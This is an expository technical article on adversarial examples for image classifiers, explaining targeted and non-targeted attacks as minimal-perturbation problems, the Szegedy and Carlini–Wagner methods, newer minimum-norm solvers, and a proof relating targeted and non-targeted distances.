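# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial examples as minimal-perturbation problems

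## What an attacker on a classifier can aim for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that looks the same to a person after the change, but an image-recognition network assigns it to an unrelated category. An attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the classifier gives one particular wrong label, chosen in advance, and non-targeted (many papers write "untargeted") if any wrong label counts as success.

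Researchers studied adversarial examples before the term existed. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could make a linear filter misclassify it while leaving the message readable, as Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017). The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that gives it a chosen label. In all these cases the attacker alters inputs to a trained model. Tampering with the training data, called poisoning, is a separate subject.

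### Classifiers and the size of a change

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of K labels. A neural network computes a score for each label, and these scores are called the logits z₁, …, z_K. A final step turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the network returns the label with the highest logit. A label's decision region is the set of all inputs that receive that label. Together the K regions fill the space of possible inputs, and an attack moves an input from one region into another.

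In a toy example, a classifier takes images of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its three logits are the three brightnesses, so the label is the number of the brightest pixel. The image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) gets label 3. An attacker who changes it to x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) gets label 2.

How large was that change? The difference x′ − x is (0, 0.3, −0.4), and the literature measures it in several ways, which Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, set out:

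- L0 counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

These measures can rank two changes differently by size, so a distance means little unless the norm is known. Adding (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) to the same image also produces label 2. This change is larger than the original in L0 (three pixels) and L2 (about 0.52), but smaller in L∞ (0.3). If every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, the original change grows from 2 to 8 in L0 and from 0.5 to 1.0 in L2, while its L∞ size stays at 0.4. Li and colleagues give this as a reason why researchers who compare images of different sizes often prefer L∞. None of the three accurately measures what a human eye notices.

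### Targeted and non-targeted attacks

Let y be the correct label of x, and suppose the classifier is initially correct, so f(x) = y. A changed input x′ is a successful non-targeted adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y. It is a successful targeted one if f(x′) = t, where t ≠ y is a label the attacker chose beforehand. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) defines them this way, usually also requiring that the change be no larger than a limit ε. In the toy example, the move to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) succeeds as a non-targeted attack and as a targeted attack with target label 2, but fails as a targeted attack with target label 1.

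Face recognition provides security examples of both targeted and non-targeted attacks. Someone who wants to enter a building as a particular authorised employee needs the system to output that employee's name. Someone who wants to walk past a camera unidentified can accept any name except their own. (If the system can also answer "no match", that answer counts as one more label.) The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls these two cases impersonation and dodging. Sharif and colleagues showed that printed eyeglass frames can serve both purposes, leading face-recognition systems either to miss the wearer or to mistake the wearer for somebody else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, includes this example.

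When a classifier has only two labels (K = 2), targeted and non-targeted attacks have the same goal. If the correct label is "malicious", the only wrong label is "benign", so an attacker who wants any wrong label is looking for the same inputs as one who wants "benign". *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that lowering the probability of the current class necessarily raises the probability of the other. Many security classifiers have only two labels, such as spam or not spam, and anomalous or not anomalous. With three or more labels the goals differ, because lowering the probability of the correct label does not determine which other label becomes the most probable.

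### What "targeted" has meant

The word "targeted" was used earlier in computer security, with a different meaning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes in *The security of machine learning* (2010), which extended a scheme they first published in 2006. They called one of the axes specificity. In their sense, a targeted attack focuses on a particular input, and an indiscriminate attack on a wide class of inputs. In one of their examples, a spammer disguises messages to get them past a filter. The attack is targeted if the spammer must get one chosen message through, and indiscriminate if any spam will do. In both cases the spammer wants the same output, "not spam". *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) uses the word the same way, and its example is also a single spam email.

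Barreno and colleagues considered only two labels, so they had little need for a term describing the output an attacker wants. They said that extending their analysis of errors to more classes was not straightforward and left it for later. For problems with many labels, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity". An error is specific if the attacker wants one given class, and generic if any class but the true one will do. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017) applied the terms "error-specific" and "error-generic" to changed inputs shown to the iCub humanoid robot. In one error-specific attack, the classifier labeled an image of a laundry detergent as a cup. Biggio and Roli adopted the same two terms and explained in a footnote that they would not use "targeted" for outputs because readers could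 confuse it with the older sense.

The distinction is useful because the two properties vary independently. A fugitive who wants to avoid being recognised, and doesn't care which other name the system outputs, mounts an attack that is targeted in the old sense and error-generic. A gang that wants the system to identify every member as the same bank manager mounts an attack that is closer to the old "indiscriminate" and error-specific. Most work on deep networks did not adopt this terminology, however, and "targeted" now usually refers to the output label, as it does from here on.

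The current NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in both senses. In discussing attackers with full access to a model, Vassilev and colleagues define an attack as targeted if the attacker selects the class of the adversarial example, and as untargeted if the example ends up in any other incorrect class, which is the distinction used here. Their glossary defines neither term, but it does define "targeted poisoning attack", which changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples. There, the word refers to singling out inputs. The document is also inconsistent about what an adversarial example must achieve. The section on evasion attacks describes changing a sample's classification to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which is the targeted aim, while the glossary requires only misclassification or misbehaviour. The word "arbitrary" can also mislead, because in that sentence it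 means whichever class the attacker picks, whereas in *Adversarial Examples* it means whichever class results from a non-targeted attack.

### Wrong compared with what?

The definitions above call an output wrong when it differs from y, the correct label of the original input. There are two other candidates, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, showed that the choice can matter a great deal. Write c(x) for the true label of x. The classifier's output on the changed input, f(x′), can be compared with:

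| Reference point | Condition for success | Name in Diochnos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label of the original input | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance |
| The model's own first prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | prediction change |
| Correct label of the changed input | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | error region |

The three conditions are equivalent under two assumptions. The first is that the model classified the original input correctly, f(x) = c(x), which makes the top two conditions the same. The second is that the change is too small to alter what the input really shows, c(x′) = c(x), which makes the top and bottom conditions the same. Both assumptions hold for a faintly altered photograph of a dog that the model labelled correctly before the change.

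The criteria in the table can disagree, as the toy classifier shows. Suppose the task is to name the brightest pixel, so the classifier never errs. Changing the input from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) changes the prediction from 3 to 2, which is not the original input's correct label. The attack therefore succeeds by the first two rows of the table. But pixel 2 is now the brightest, so the new prediction is correct, and by the last row no adversarial example exists at any distance.

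Diochnos and colleagues also found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied rules over random strings of bits that output "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. For a learned rule with h bits on its list, changing the prediction takes an average of h/2 + 2⁻ʰ flips. If the true rule is different and lists c bits, reaching an actual error takes an average of at most 1 + min(h, c) flips. On average, with a learned rule of 100 bits and a true rule of 5, changing the prediction takes about 50 flips, while reaching an error takes at most 6. An attacker can make the correct answer "yes" by setting the few bits on the true rule's list to 1, but the longer learned rule still outputs "no", which is now an error.

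On these grounds they recommend the error-region definition as the default, since it is the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier has made a mistake. However, applying it requires the true label of every changed input, and a test set has labels only for the originals. For image classifiers, using the original label instead probably makes little difference. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the changes are slight. In everything that follows, "wrong" therefore means different from y, the correct label of the original input.

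If a model already mislabels an input, the smallest perturbation needed for a non-targeted attack is zero. Benchmarks differ in how they count such inputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) excludes them when calculating the success rate of a non-targeted attack but divides by the whole test set for a targeted one, so the two rates have different denominators.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

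An attacker's aim becomes a mathematical problem once the size of the change enters it, and it can enter in two ways. In the minimal-distance problem the attacker looks for the smallest change that works. Its size is the non-targeted distance d(x) if any wrong label will do, and the targeted distance d_t(x) if the label must be t:

d(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ y }

d_t(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) = t }

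Here ‖·‖ is whichever norm is in use, and x′ ranges over valid inputs, such as images whose brightnesses stay between 0 and 1. The fixed-budget problem is only to determine whether some change no larger than a preset size ε succeeds. Dong and colleagues call the solutions to the minimal-perturbation problem adversarial examples with an "optimized" perturbation, and those to the fixed-budget problem adversarial examples with a "constrained" perturbation.

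The smallest L∞ change that moves the toy image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) out of label 3 raises pixel 2 and lowers pixel 3 by the same amount. A change of 0.2 brings both pixels to a brightness of 0.7, and any larger change switches the label, so d(x) = 0.2. Reaching label 1 requires closing the gap of 0.7 between pixels 1 and 3 from both sides, so d₁(x) = 0.35. If perturbations are limited to ε = 0.1, no attack can succeed. At ε = 0.3, a non-targeted attack can succeed, but one targeting label 1 cannot. At ε = 0.4, both can.

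This holds in general. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so as the budget grows, the answer switches from "no" to "yes" only once, at the distance. The answer could be either only when ε exactly equals the distance. In the toy example, the two pixels tie at that point, and the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties. The definitions therefore use the infimum (inf), the value that the sizes of successful changes can approach but need not reach.

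The distances for a whole test set determine robust accuracy, the share of inputs still labelled correctly after an attack with a given budget ε. Suppose five images have non-targeted distances of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, where the 0 belongs to an image the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is 80% with no attack, 40% at ε = 0.04 and 20% at ε = 0.06. The five distances determine the entire curve of robust accuracy against ε. A single fixed-budget test shows only whether each distance is above or below ε, so finding a distance takes a series of tests. With binary search, ten tests narrow a distance from an interval of length 1 to one shorter than 0.001. Dong and colleagues drew their curves by counting distances for attacks that minimised them and by searching over ε for attacks that did not.

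Robustness is worth measuring over a range of perturbation budgets ε, because a comparison of defences at one budget may not hold at another. In tests with 15 attacks and 16 defended or undefended models, which of two defences looked more robust could depend on the budget.

All of this assumes exact solutions, but solving either problem exactly is usually intractable for a neural network. Finding a working change of size 0.05 proves that the minimum distance is at most 0.05, but failing to find one within 0.05 proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. Binary search has the same weakness, because an attack can fail at a budget where a successful change exists.

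Both d(x) and d_t(x) depend on the classifier, the input and the norm, but not on what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge affects the search for an adversarial change, which may exist even if no one could find it. Unless stated otherwise, we assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. Few real attackers know this much. The main reason to study this case, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

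## The targeted attack as a minimal-distance problem

Given an image x with m pixel values and a target label l, Szegedy and colleagues look for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The smallest possible ‖r‖₂ is the targeted distance d_t(x) in the L2 norm. The first constraint requires the classifier to give the changed image the target label, written t in the previous section. The second is a box constraint, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

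If f already assigns x the label l, then r = 0 satisfies both constraints and is the minimal perturbation. The problem is therefore nontrivial only when l ≠ f(x).

For the toy image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), whose label is the number of its brightest pixel, the nearest image on the border of label 2 is (0.2, 0.7, 0.7). The change is (0, 0.2, −0.2), with an L2 size of about 0.283. No other change of that size reaches label 2, because the decision region of label 2 is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region has only one point nearest to a given image in L2. The decision regions of a neural network need not be convex. For example, if a one-pixel classifier gives the target label to any brightness below 0.3 or above 0.7, an image with brightness 0.5 has two nearest border points, 0.3 and 0.7. Szegedy and colleagues allow for such ties by picking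 one minimiser arbitrarily.

The best-known demonstration in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" made AlexNet, an image-recognition network, label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 examples was about 0.0065. Distortion here is the L2 size of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so it measures the typical change per value.

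### Replacing the label with a loss

Neural-network attacks usually rely on gradients, which give the rate at which some quantity changes as each pixel changes. The label's gradient is unhelpful because it is zero inside each decision region, where the label is constant, and undefined at the border, where the label jumps. An optimiser starting at the toy image therefore can't use it to determine whether to brighten or darken pixel 2.

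Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the label constraint with a surrogate loss:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is typically cross-entropy, −log p_t, where p_t is the probability that the network assigns to the target label. It falls smoothly as p_t rises. This formulation is a penalty method, in which the optimiser may violate the original constraint, but the objective includes a penalty for doing so. The constant c sets the relative weight of distance and loss.

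For each value of c, they minimised the objective with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), which computes each step using an estimate of the objective's curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel within its limits. An outer search varied c.

The attacker should search for the largest c that still produces the target label. Here c multiplies the distance, so a large c penalizes any change heavily and leaves the image as it is. With cross-entropy and the toy classifier, the best change is zero whenever c is above about 0.86. Between 0.86 and 0.75 the image changes but keeps label 3. Below 0.75 it gets label 2, and the change keeps growing as c falls, until for every c below about 0.25 the result is (0, 1, 0). That image is 1.05 away from the original, nearly four times the true minimum of 0.283.

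The 2013 paper describes the opposite, a line search for "the minimum c > 0" at which the minimiser has the target label. Taken literally, this search leads to the most distant image, and no smallest positive c exists anyway. The description would be right if c multiplied the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same mistake. It multiplies the distance by c, then describes trying increasingly large values until the attack succeeds. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) avoids the mistake by stating only that the search varies c. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) re-implements the attack with a search that is correct for a constant on the loss. It bisects between a constant that fails and one that succeeds. The lower end is zero, which always fails. To find the upper end, the search starts from a very low value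 and raises it exponentially until the attack succeeds.

Dividing the objective by c turns one convention into the other, with 1/c as the new constant. Both can express the same attack, as long as the search over the constant runs in the right direction for the convention used.

### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty approach but changed the loss, the treatment of the box constraint and the position of c. Their L2 attack minimises:

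‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

The inner part of g is a margin, the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. For the toy image and target label 2, it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The margin is zero when the target ties for the highest logit and negative when the target's logit is the highest. With κ = 0, the outer maximum keeps g from falling below zero, so moving the image deeper into the target region doesn't reduce g further. Only the distance term then matters, and minimising it moves the image back towards the original.

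They chose this loss after testing seven candidates on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target labels, the margin computed from logits succeeded every time, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were on average about a quarter larger than those found with the logit margin.

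They explain this by tracking the logits along the straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. The target logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the target probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image. A loss based directly on that probability needs a very large c to begin changing the image, but the same c overwhelms the distance term once the curve steepens. For one such loss, (0.5 − p_t) cut off at zero, the average c was 10⁶.

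Carlini and Wagner also apply this explanation to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. The derivative of −log p_t with respect to the target logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is improbable, so the initial gradient is not small. The longer distances more likely arise because cross-entropy never reaches zero, so minimizing it favors further changes even inside the target region.

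For one image and one target label, the attack runs as follows:

1. Replace the image by a variable w with no limits, setting x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid image, and the box constraint disappears.
2. Choose a value of c and minimise the objective over w with 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.
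3. If the result has label t, lower c; if not, raise it. Repeat for 20 rounds of binary search.
4. Repeat the descent from several random points near the original image, to reduce the risk of getting stuck, and keep the closest success.
5. Round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If rounding has spoiled the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

Clipping is a simpler way than the tanh substitution to keep pixels in range. Clipping the image after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, because the gradient vanishes for a pixel that has moved past its limit. In the tests with random targets and the logit-margin loss, clipping after each step gave distances within 2% of those from tanh, so this choice mattered much less than the choice of loss.

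The attacks for other norms need further adjustments. In L∞, the distance term penalises only the largest pixel change, so gradient descent tends to shrink the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by 10% each time all the changes fall below it. L0 has no useful gradient, so they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that contributes little, until the attack fails. Both versions start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds, because c multiplies the loss and increasing it gives the loss more weight relative to distance.

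### Confidence

The parameter κ, the attack's confidence, sets how far the target logit must lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, a tie is enough. With κ = 0.2, the toy attack on label 2 must make pixel 2 brighter than pixel 3 by 0.2. This takes a change of (0, 0.3, −0.3) and raises the L2 distance from 0.283 to 0.424. A positive κ therefore changes the problem to finding the distance to a smaller region inside the target region, and that distance is never less than d_t(x).

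The extra distance makes an adversarial example more likely to transfer, meaning that it also fools models other than the one used to build it. Carlini and Wagner trained two models on separate halves of the MNIST training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that fooled the other model rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. The success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40 when they transferred examples to a model trained with defensive distillation, a defence in which one network learns from another's softened output probabilities.

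Because κ is a difference between logits, its meaning depends on their scale. The L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network in these experiments and 482 for a distilled one, so a margin of 20 is demanding for the ordinary network but slight for the distilled one. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists κ, under the name "confidence", as a setting alongside the step size, the number of search rounds and the initial c. Zero is the right value of κ for estimating a distance.

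The same difference in scale shows how much can depend on the surrogate loss. On the distilled network, the output probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and L-BFGS made no progress. When Carlini and Wagner used the logit margin as the loss instead, L-BFGS no longer failed, which showed that the distilled network still had adversarial examples.

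### When the two problems share a solution

Carlini and Wagner state that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent in the sense that, for some c > 0, they have the same optimal solution. Whether a successful solution is the nearest one is a separate question from whether any c succeeds at all.

For the first question, suppose that the loss g is zero throughout the target region and positive outside it, as the clipped margin is when κ = 0 (counting a tie as success). If an image x′ globally minimises distance plus c · g, and g(x′) = 0, then x′ is a nearest image with label t. Any closer image in the target region would also have zero loss and so a smaller total, and x′ would not be the minimiser. This argument does not need convexity, and it holds for every c for which the minimiser has zero loss.

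Whether such a c exists depends on how fast the loss grows outside the region. Let dist(x′) be the distance from x′ to the target region, and suppose that for some α > 0

g(x′) ≥ α · dist(x′) for every valid image x′.

Take c ≥ 1/α, and let s be the point of the target region nearest to x′. Then

‖x′ − x‖ + c · g(x′) ≥ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖s − x′‖ ≥ ‖s − x‖ ≥ d_t(x).

The middle step uses the triangle inequality. Therefore, no image can have a lower total than the nearest image with label t, whose total is d_t(x). Such a penalty is called exact in optimisation theory because a finite c is enough. If the objective uses the squared distance, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same reasoning gives c ≥ 2d_t(x)/α.

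In the toy example with target label 2, the growth condition holds for every valid image with α = √1.5, or about 1.22, so with the ordinary distance any c above about 0.82 is guaranteed to be enough. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) needs less, because its pixel 1 stays darker than the other two. Any c above about 0.71 moves it exactly to the border, and any smaller c leaves it where it started. With the squared distance, the image moves gradually as c grows, reaches the border at c = 0.4, and stays there for any larger c.

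The growth condition fails if the loss flattens near the border. Squaring the toy margin is enough to cause this. With the squared distance and c = 10, the best change is about (0, 0.190, −0.190), and with c = 100 it is about (0, 0.199, −0.199). The image approaches the border as c grows but never reaches it, so no finite c satisfies Carlini and Wagner's claim.

Their claim does hold for the networks they mainly studied, which use ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the image, so the clipped margin satisfies the growth condition for some α > 0 on the bounded set of valid images, provided at least one valid image has label t. However, the theory gives no convenient value for α, and a very small α means a very large c.

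Cross-entropy is different because it is not zero on the target region. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their penalty method would give the exact solution if the loss were convex, and Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) repeat this in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*. This is true with two labels, since the classifier chooses the target exactly when −log p_t falls below log 2, but it can fail with three or more. The toy classifier has a convex cross-entropy, yet the closest image that the penalised problem can produce for label 2 is about (0.12, 0.74, 0.74), at a distance of 0.301 instead of the minimum 0.283. Part of the change darkens pixel 1, which raises the probability of label 2 but is unnecessary because pixel 1 was already too dark to determine the label. The penalised problem finds the smallest change that achieves a certain target probability, which need not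 be the smallest change that achieves the target label.

### What non-convexity does in practice

The argument for exactness assumes a global minimiser, but gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a local one. Carlini and Wagner ran the logit-margin attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the distances grew as c increased. For global minimisers, the distance would have stayed constant from the first successful c onwards, so the growth comes from the search. When c is large, the first steps mostly reduce the loss as fast as possible, with little effect from the distance term, and the image can enter the target region far from the region's nearest point to the original.

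This is why the size of c matters even though, in theory, any successful value would do. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest successful c, which keeps the two terms in balance during the descent. The resulting distance was within 5% of the smallest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures measure the loss from the choice of c, so the gap to the true minimum distance could be larger. The binary search also assumes that if one value of c succeeds, every larger value does too. That is guaranteed for global minimisers, but gradient descent may succeed at one value and fail at a slightly larger one.

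A good c for one image can be useless for another. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the attack's best constants on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained to resist attacks often needed larger values. No single constant can replace the search, which at 20 rounds of 10,000 steps takes 200,000 gradient computations for one image, one target label and one starting point.

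### Minimum-norm attacks in current use

Both attacks are now of interest mainly as the origins of newer methods, which solve the same constrained problem without searching for c. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled a pool of seven minimum-norm solvers: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and APGD_min, the last of which they introduced. All seven can target a chosen label. Neither L-BFGS nor Carlini and Wagner's attack is in the pool. Each run is limited to 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. By that count, the 200,000 gradient computations above would take 400,000 queries.

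DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which Rony and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes the distance from the objective and controls it directly. At each step, the attack moves the image in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy for the target label, then rescales the total change to a set length. The next length is multiplied by 1 − γ if the current image already has the target label, and by 1 + γ otherwise. The length soon oscillates around the distance to the border, and each pair of one decrease and one increase multiplies it by 1 − γ². On ImageNet, a non-targeted version took less than 10 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) extends the idea to other norms. APGD_min also shrinks its radius after a success and expands it after a failure.

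ALMA stays closer to the penalty approach. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed c with a multiplier that rises during the descent while the image lacks the required label and falls once it has it. In classical augmented Lagrangian methods, the multiplier settles only after repeated rounds of minimisation. ALMA updates it at every step and smooths the updates, because otherwise the multiplier spikes and pushes the image too far. On one MNIST image, smoothing cut the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant does not change the loss.

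These methods are still in use. The L2 ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built from their pool of attacks combine ALMA, PDGD and APGD_min, but not DDN. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) applies an augmented Lagrangian to half the squared norm, with separate multipliers for the label and for other constraints on the input.

### What the attack returns

Anyone can check that a targeted attack succeeded by running the classifier on the changed image. That image's distance from x is only an upper bound on the minimal distance d_t(x), and Scionis and colleagues say the same about the results of current solvers.

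A targeted attack can return an example much farther away than the nearest one, especially when it isn't designed to minimise distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compares two ways of giving an image the label "plane". Minimising the loss within an L2 budget of 0.5 returned an example at distance 0.494, while a direct search for the nearest point on the decision boundary found one at 0.178. Both are valid targeted examples, and even 0.178 is only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

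Attacks designed to minimise the change can also produce changes of different sizes. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) tested three methods for changing as few pixels as possible on 100 MNIST images. A penalty method changed about 11 pixels on average with one inner solver and about 29 with another, while a method without the penalty changed about 17. The differences come from the search procedures, since the minimum for each image does not depend on the solver.

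Measuring how much an attack overestimates the minimal distance requires a method that can prove no closer example exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used Reluplex, a verification program for ReLU networks. For each of 10 images and each of the 9 wrong labels, Carlini and Wagner's attack supplied an initial targeted example, and Reluplex started from it to search for a provably nearest one in the L1 or L∞ norm. Some of the 90 searches for each network and norm ran out of time.

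Upper bounds also leave the order of the target labels by distance uncertain. If an attack returns a distance of 0.30 for one label and 0.32 for another, the second may still be nearer, because its search may have stopped further above that label's minimum distance.

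## Why the smallest targeted distance equals the non-targeted distance

For an input x with correct label y, the non-targeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances:

d(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

On the toy image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the targeted L∞ distances are 0.35 for label 1 and 0.2 for label 2, and the non-targeted distance is also 0.2. The smallest targeted distance equals the non-targeted distance for every classifier, and the proof is short. This equality doesn't imply that targeted and non-targeted attacks are equivalent.

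### The proof

Let R_t be the decision region of label t, and let W be the set of all inputs with a wrong label. W is the union of the K − 1 regions R_t with t ≠ y. The non-targeted distance d(x) is the distance from x to W, and the targeted distance d_t(x) is the distance from x to R_t. The claim is therefore that the distance to a union is the smallest of the distances to its parts, just as the distance from a house to the nearest shop is the smallest of the distances to the nearest bakery, the nearest pharmacy and the nearest shop of every other kind.

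The proof consists of two inequalities.

1. d(x) ≤ min d_t(x). Every input with label t belongs to W. An infimum over W therefore cannot exceed the infimum over R_t, and this is true for each t ≠ y.
2. d(x) ≥ min d_t(x). Take any x′ in W. It has some wrong label s, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ d_s(x), and d_s(x) is at least the smallest of the targeted distances. No input in W is closer than that, so d(x) cannot be smaller either.

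If the classifier never outputs a certain label, that label's region is empty. The infimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the label does not affect the minimum.

The proof requires only that every input gets exactly one label, that the number of labels is finite, and that the attacker measures changes in the same way, over the same set of valid inputs, whichever label is the target. The regions can be non-convex or split into many separate pieces, and the logits can be any functions. The measure of change need not be a norm. For example, the equality holds for L0, which isn't strictly a norm because doubling a change does not double the number of changed pixels.

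### From distances to solutions

Any successful targeted example is also a successful non-targeted one, because the model gives it a wrong label. The size of its perturbation is therefore an upper bound on d(x), whichever target the attacker chose. Scionis and colleagues rely on this when they measure non-targeted robustness. They run some of their solvers towards each of the nine wrong labels the model is most confident in, but accept any misclassification found during the search, even if its label is not the target.

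An optimal solution for the nearest target is also an optimal non-targeted solution, since its size is d(x). An attacker can therefore solve the non-targeted problem by solving the targeted problem for each of the K − 1 wrong labels and keeping the smallest change. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, list this as one way to carry out a non-targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner call it the "best case" of a targeted attack, in which they attack every incorrect class and report the one that was least difficult.

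Carlini and Wagner state the equality informally in a footnote. They describe an untargeted attack as "a more efficient (and often less accurate) method of running a targeted attack" on each label and keeping the closest result. "Less accurate" can only refer to the search, because the two procedures would give the same distance if both found exact minima.

Conversely, an optimal non-targeted solution also solves one of the targeted problems. Let x* be an optimal non-targeted solution, and let s be its label. If another input with label s were closer to x, it would be a closer input with a wrong label, so x* would not be optimal. Therefore x* is an optimal targeted solution for s, and d_s(x) = d(x).

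A non-targeted solution gives the exact targeted distance only for the label it reaches. For every other wrong label t, it gives only the lower bound d_t(x) ≥ d(x). If one image's wrong labels lie at distances 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and another's lie at 0.5, 4 and 9, a perfect non-targeted attack returns 0.5 for both. This result doesn't show that an attacker could choose almost freely among the labels for the first image but would have almost no choice for the second. Finding all the distances requires solving the targeted problem for each label.

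A single targeted result is just as limited, because it bounds d(x) from above but doesn't rule out a closer adversarial example with another label. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) makes this point about "targeted robustness", which Gopinath and colleagues introduced to describe a guarantee that a network will not give a certain input a certain label. Even if a network is guaranteed not to give an input its second most likely label, it may still misclassify the input as something else.

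Non-targeted robustness still implies targeted robustness when probabilities replace distances, but the converse becomes weaker. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) treats the example of an attacker who wants pictures of pandas labelled "gibbon". If the classifier labels perturbed pandas correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, then it outputs "gibbon" with probability at most δ. Conversely, if each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability at most δ, it follows only that the probability of an error is at most (K − 1)δ, because the probabilities of the wrong labels add up. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.001, that bound is 0.999, which guarantees almost nothing. Distances don't have this problem, because if every wrong label is at least 0.5 away, then so is the nearest.

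### Turning a targeted problem into a non-targeted one

So far, targeted solutions have supplied the non-targeted one. The reduction also runs the other way, if the attacker may change the classifier. Fix a target t and merge all the remaining labels into one. The merged classifier outputs "t" when f outputs t, and "other" in every other case. Now treat "other" as the correct label of x. The only wrong label left is t, so the merged classifier's non-targeted distance at x is

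inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) = t } = d_t(x).

For target label 1, the merged classifier distinguishes only whether pixel 1 is the brightest. At the toy image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), its non-targeted L∞ distance is 0.35, the same as the original classifier's targeted distance for label 1.

A merged classifier can use z_t and max_{i≠t} z_i as its two logits. Their difference is the margin in Carlini and Wagner's loss, so Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on f is a non-targeted attack on the merged classifier.

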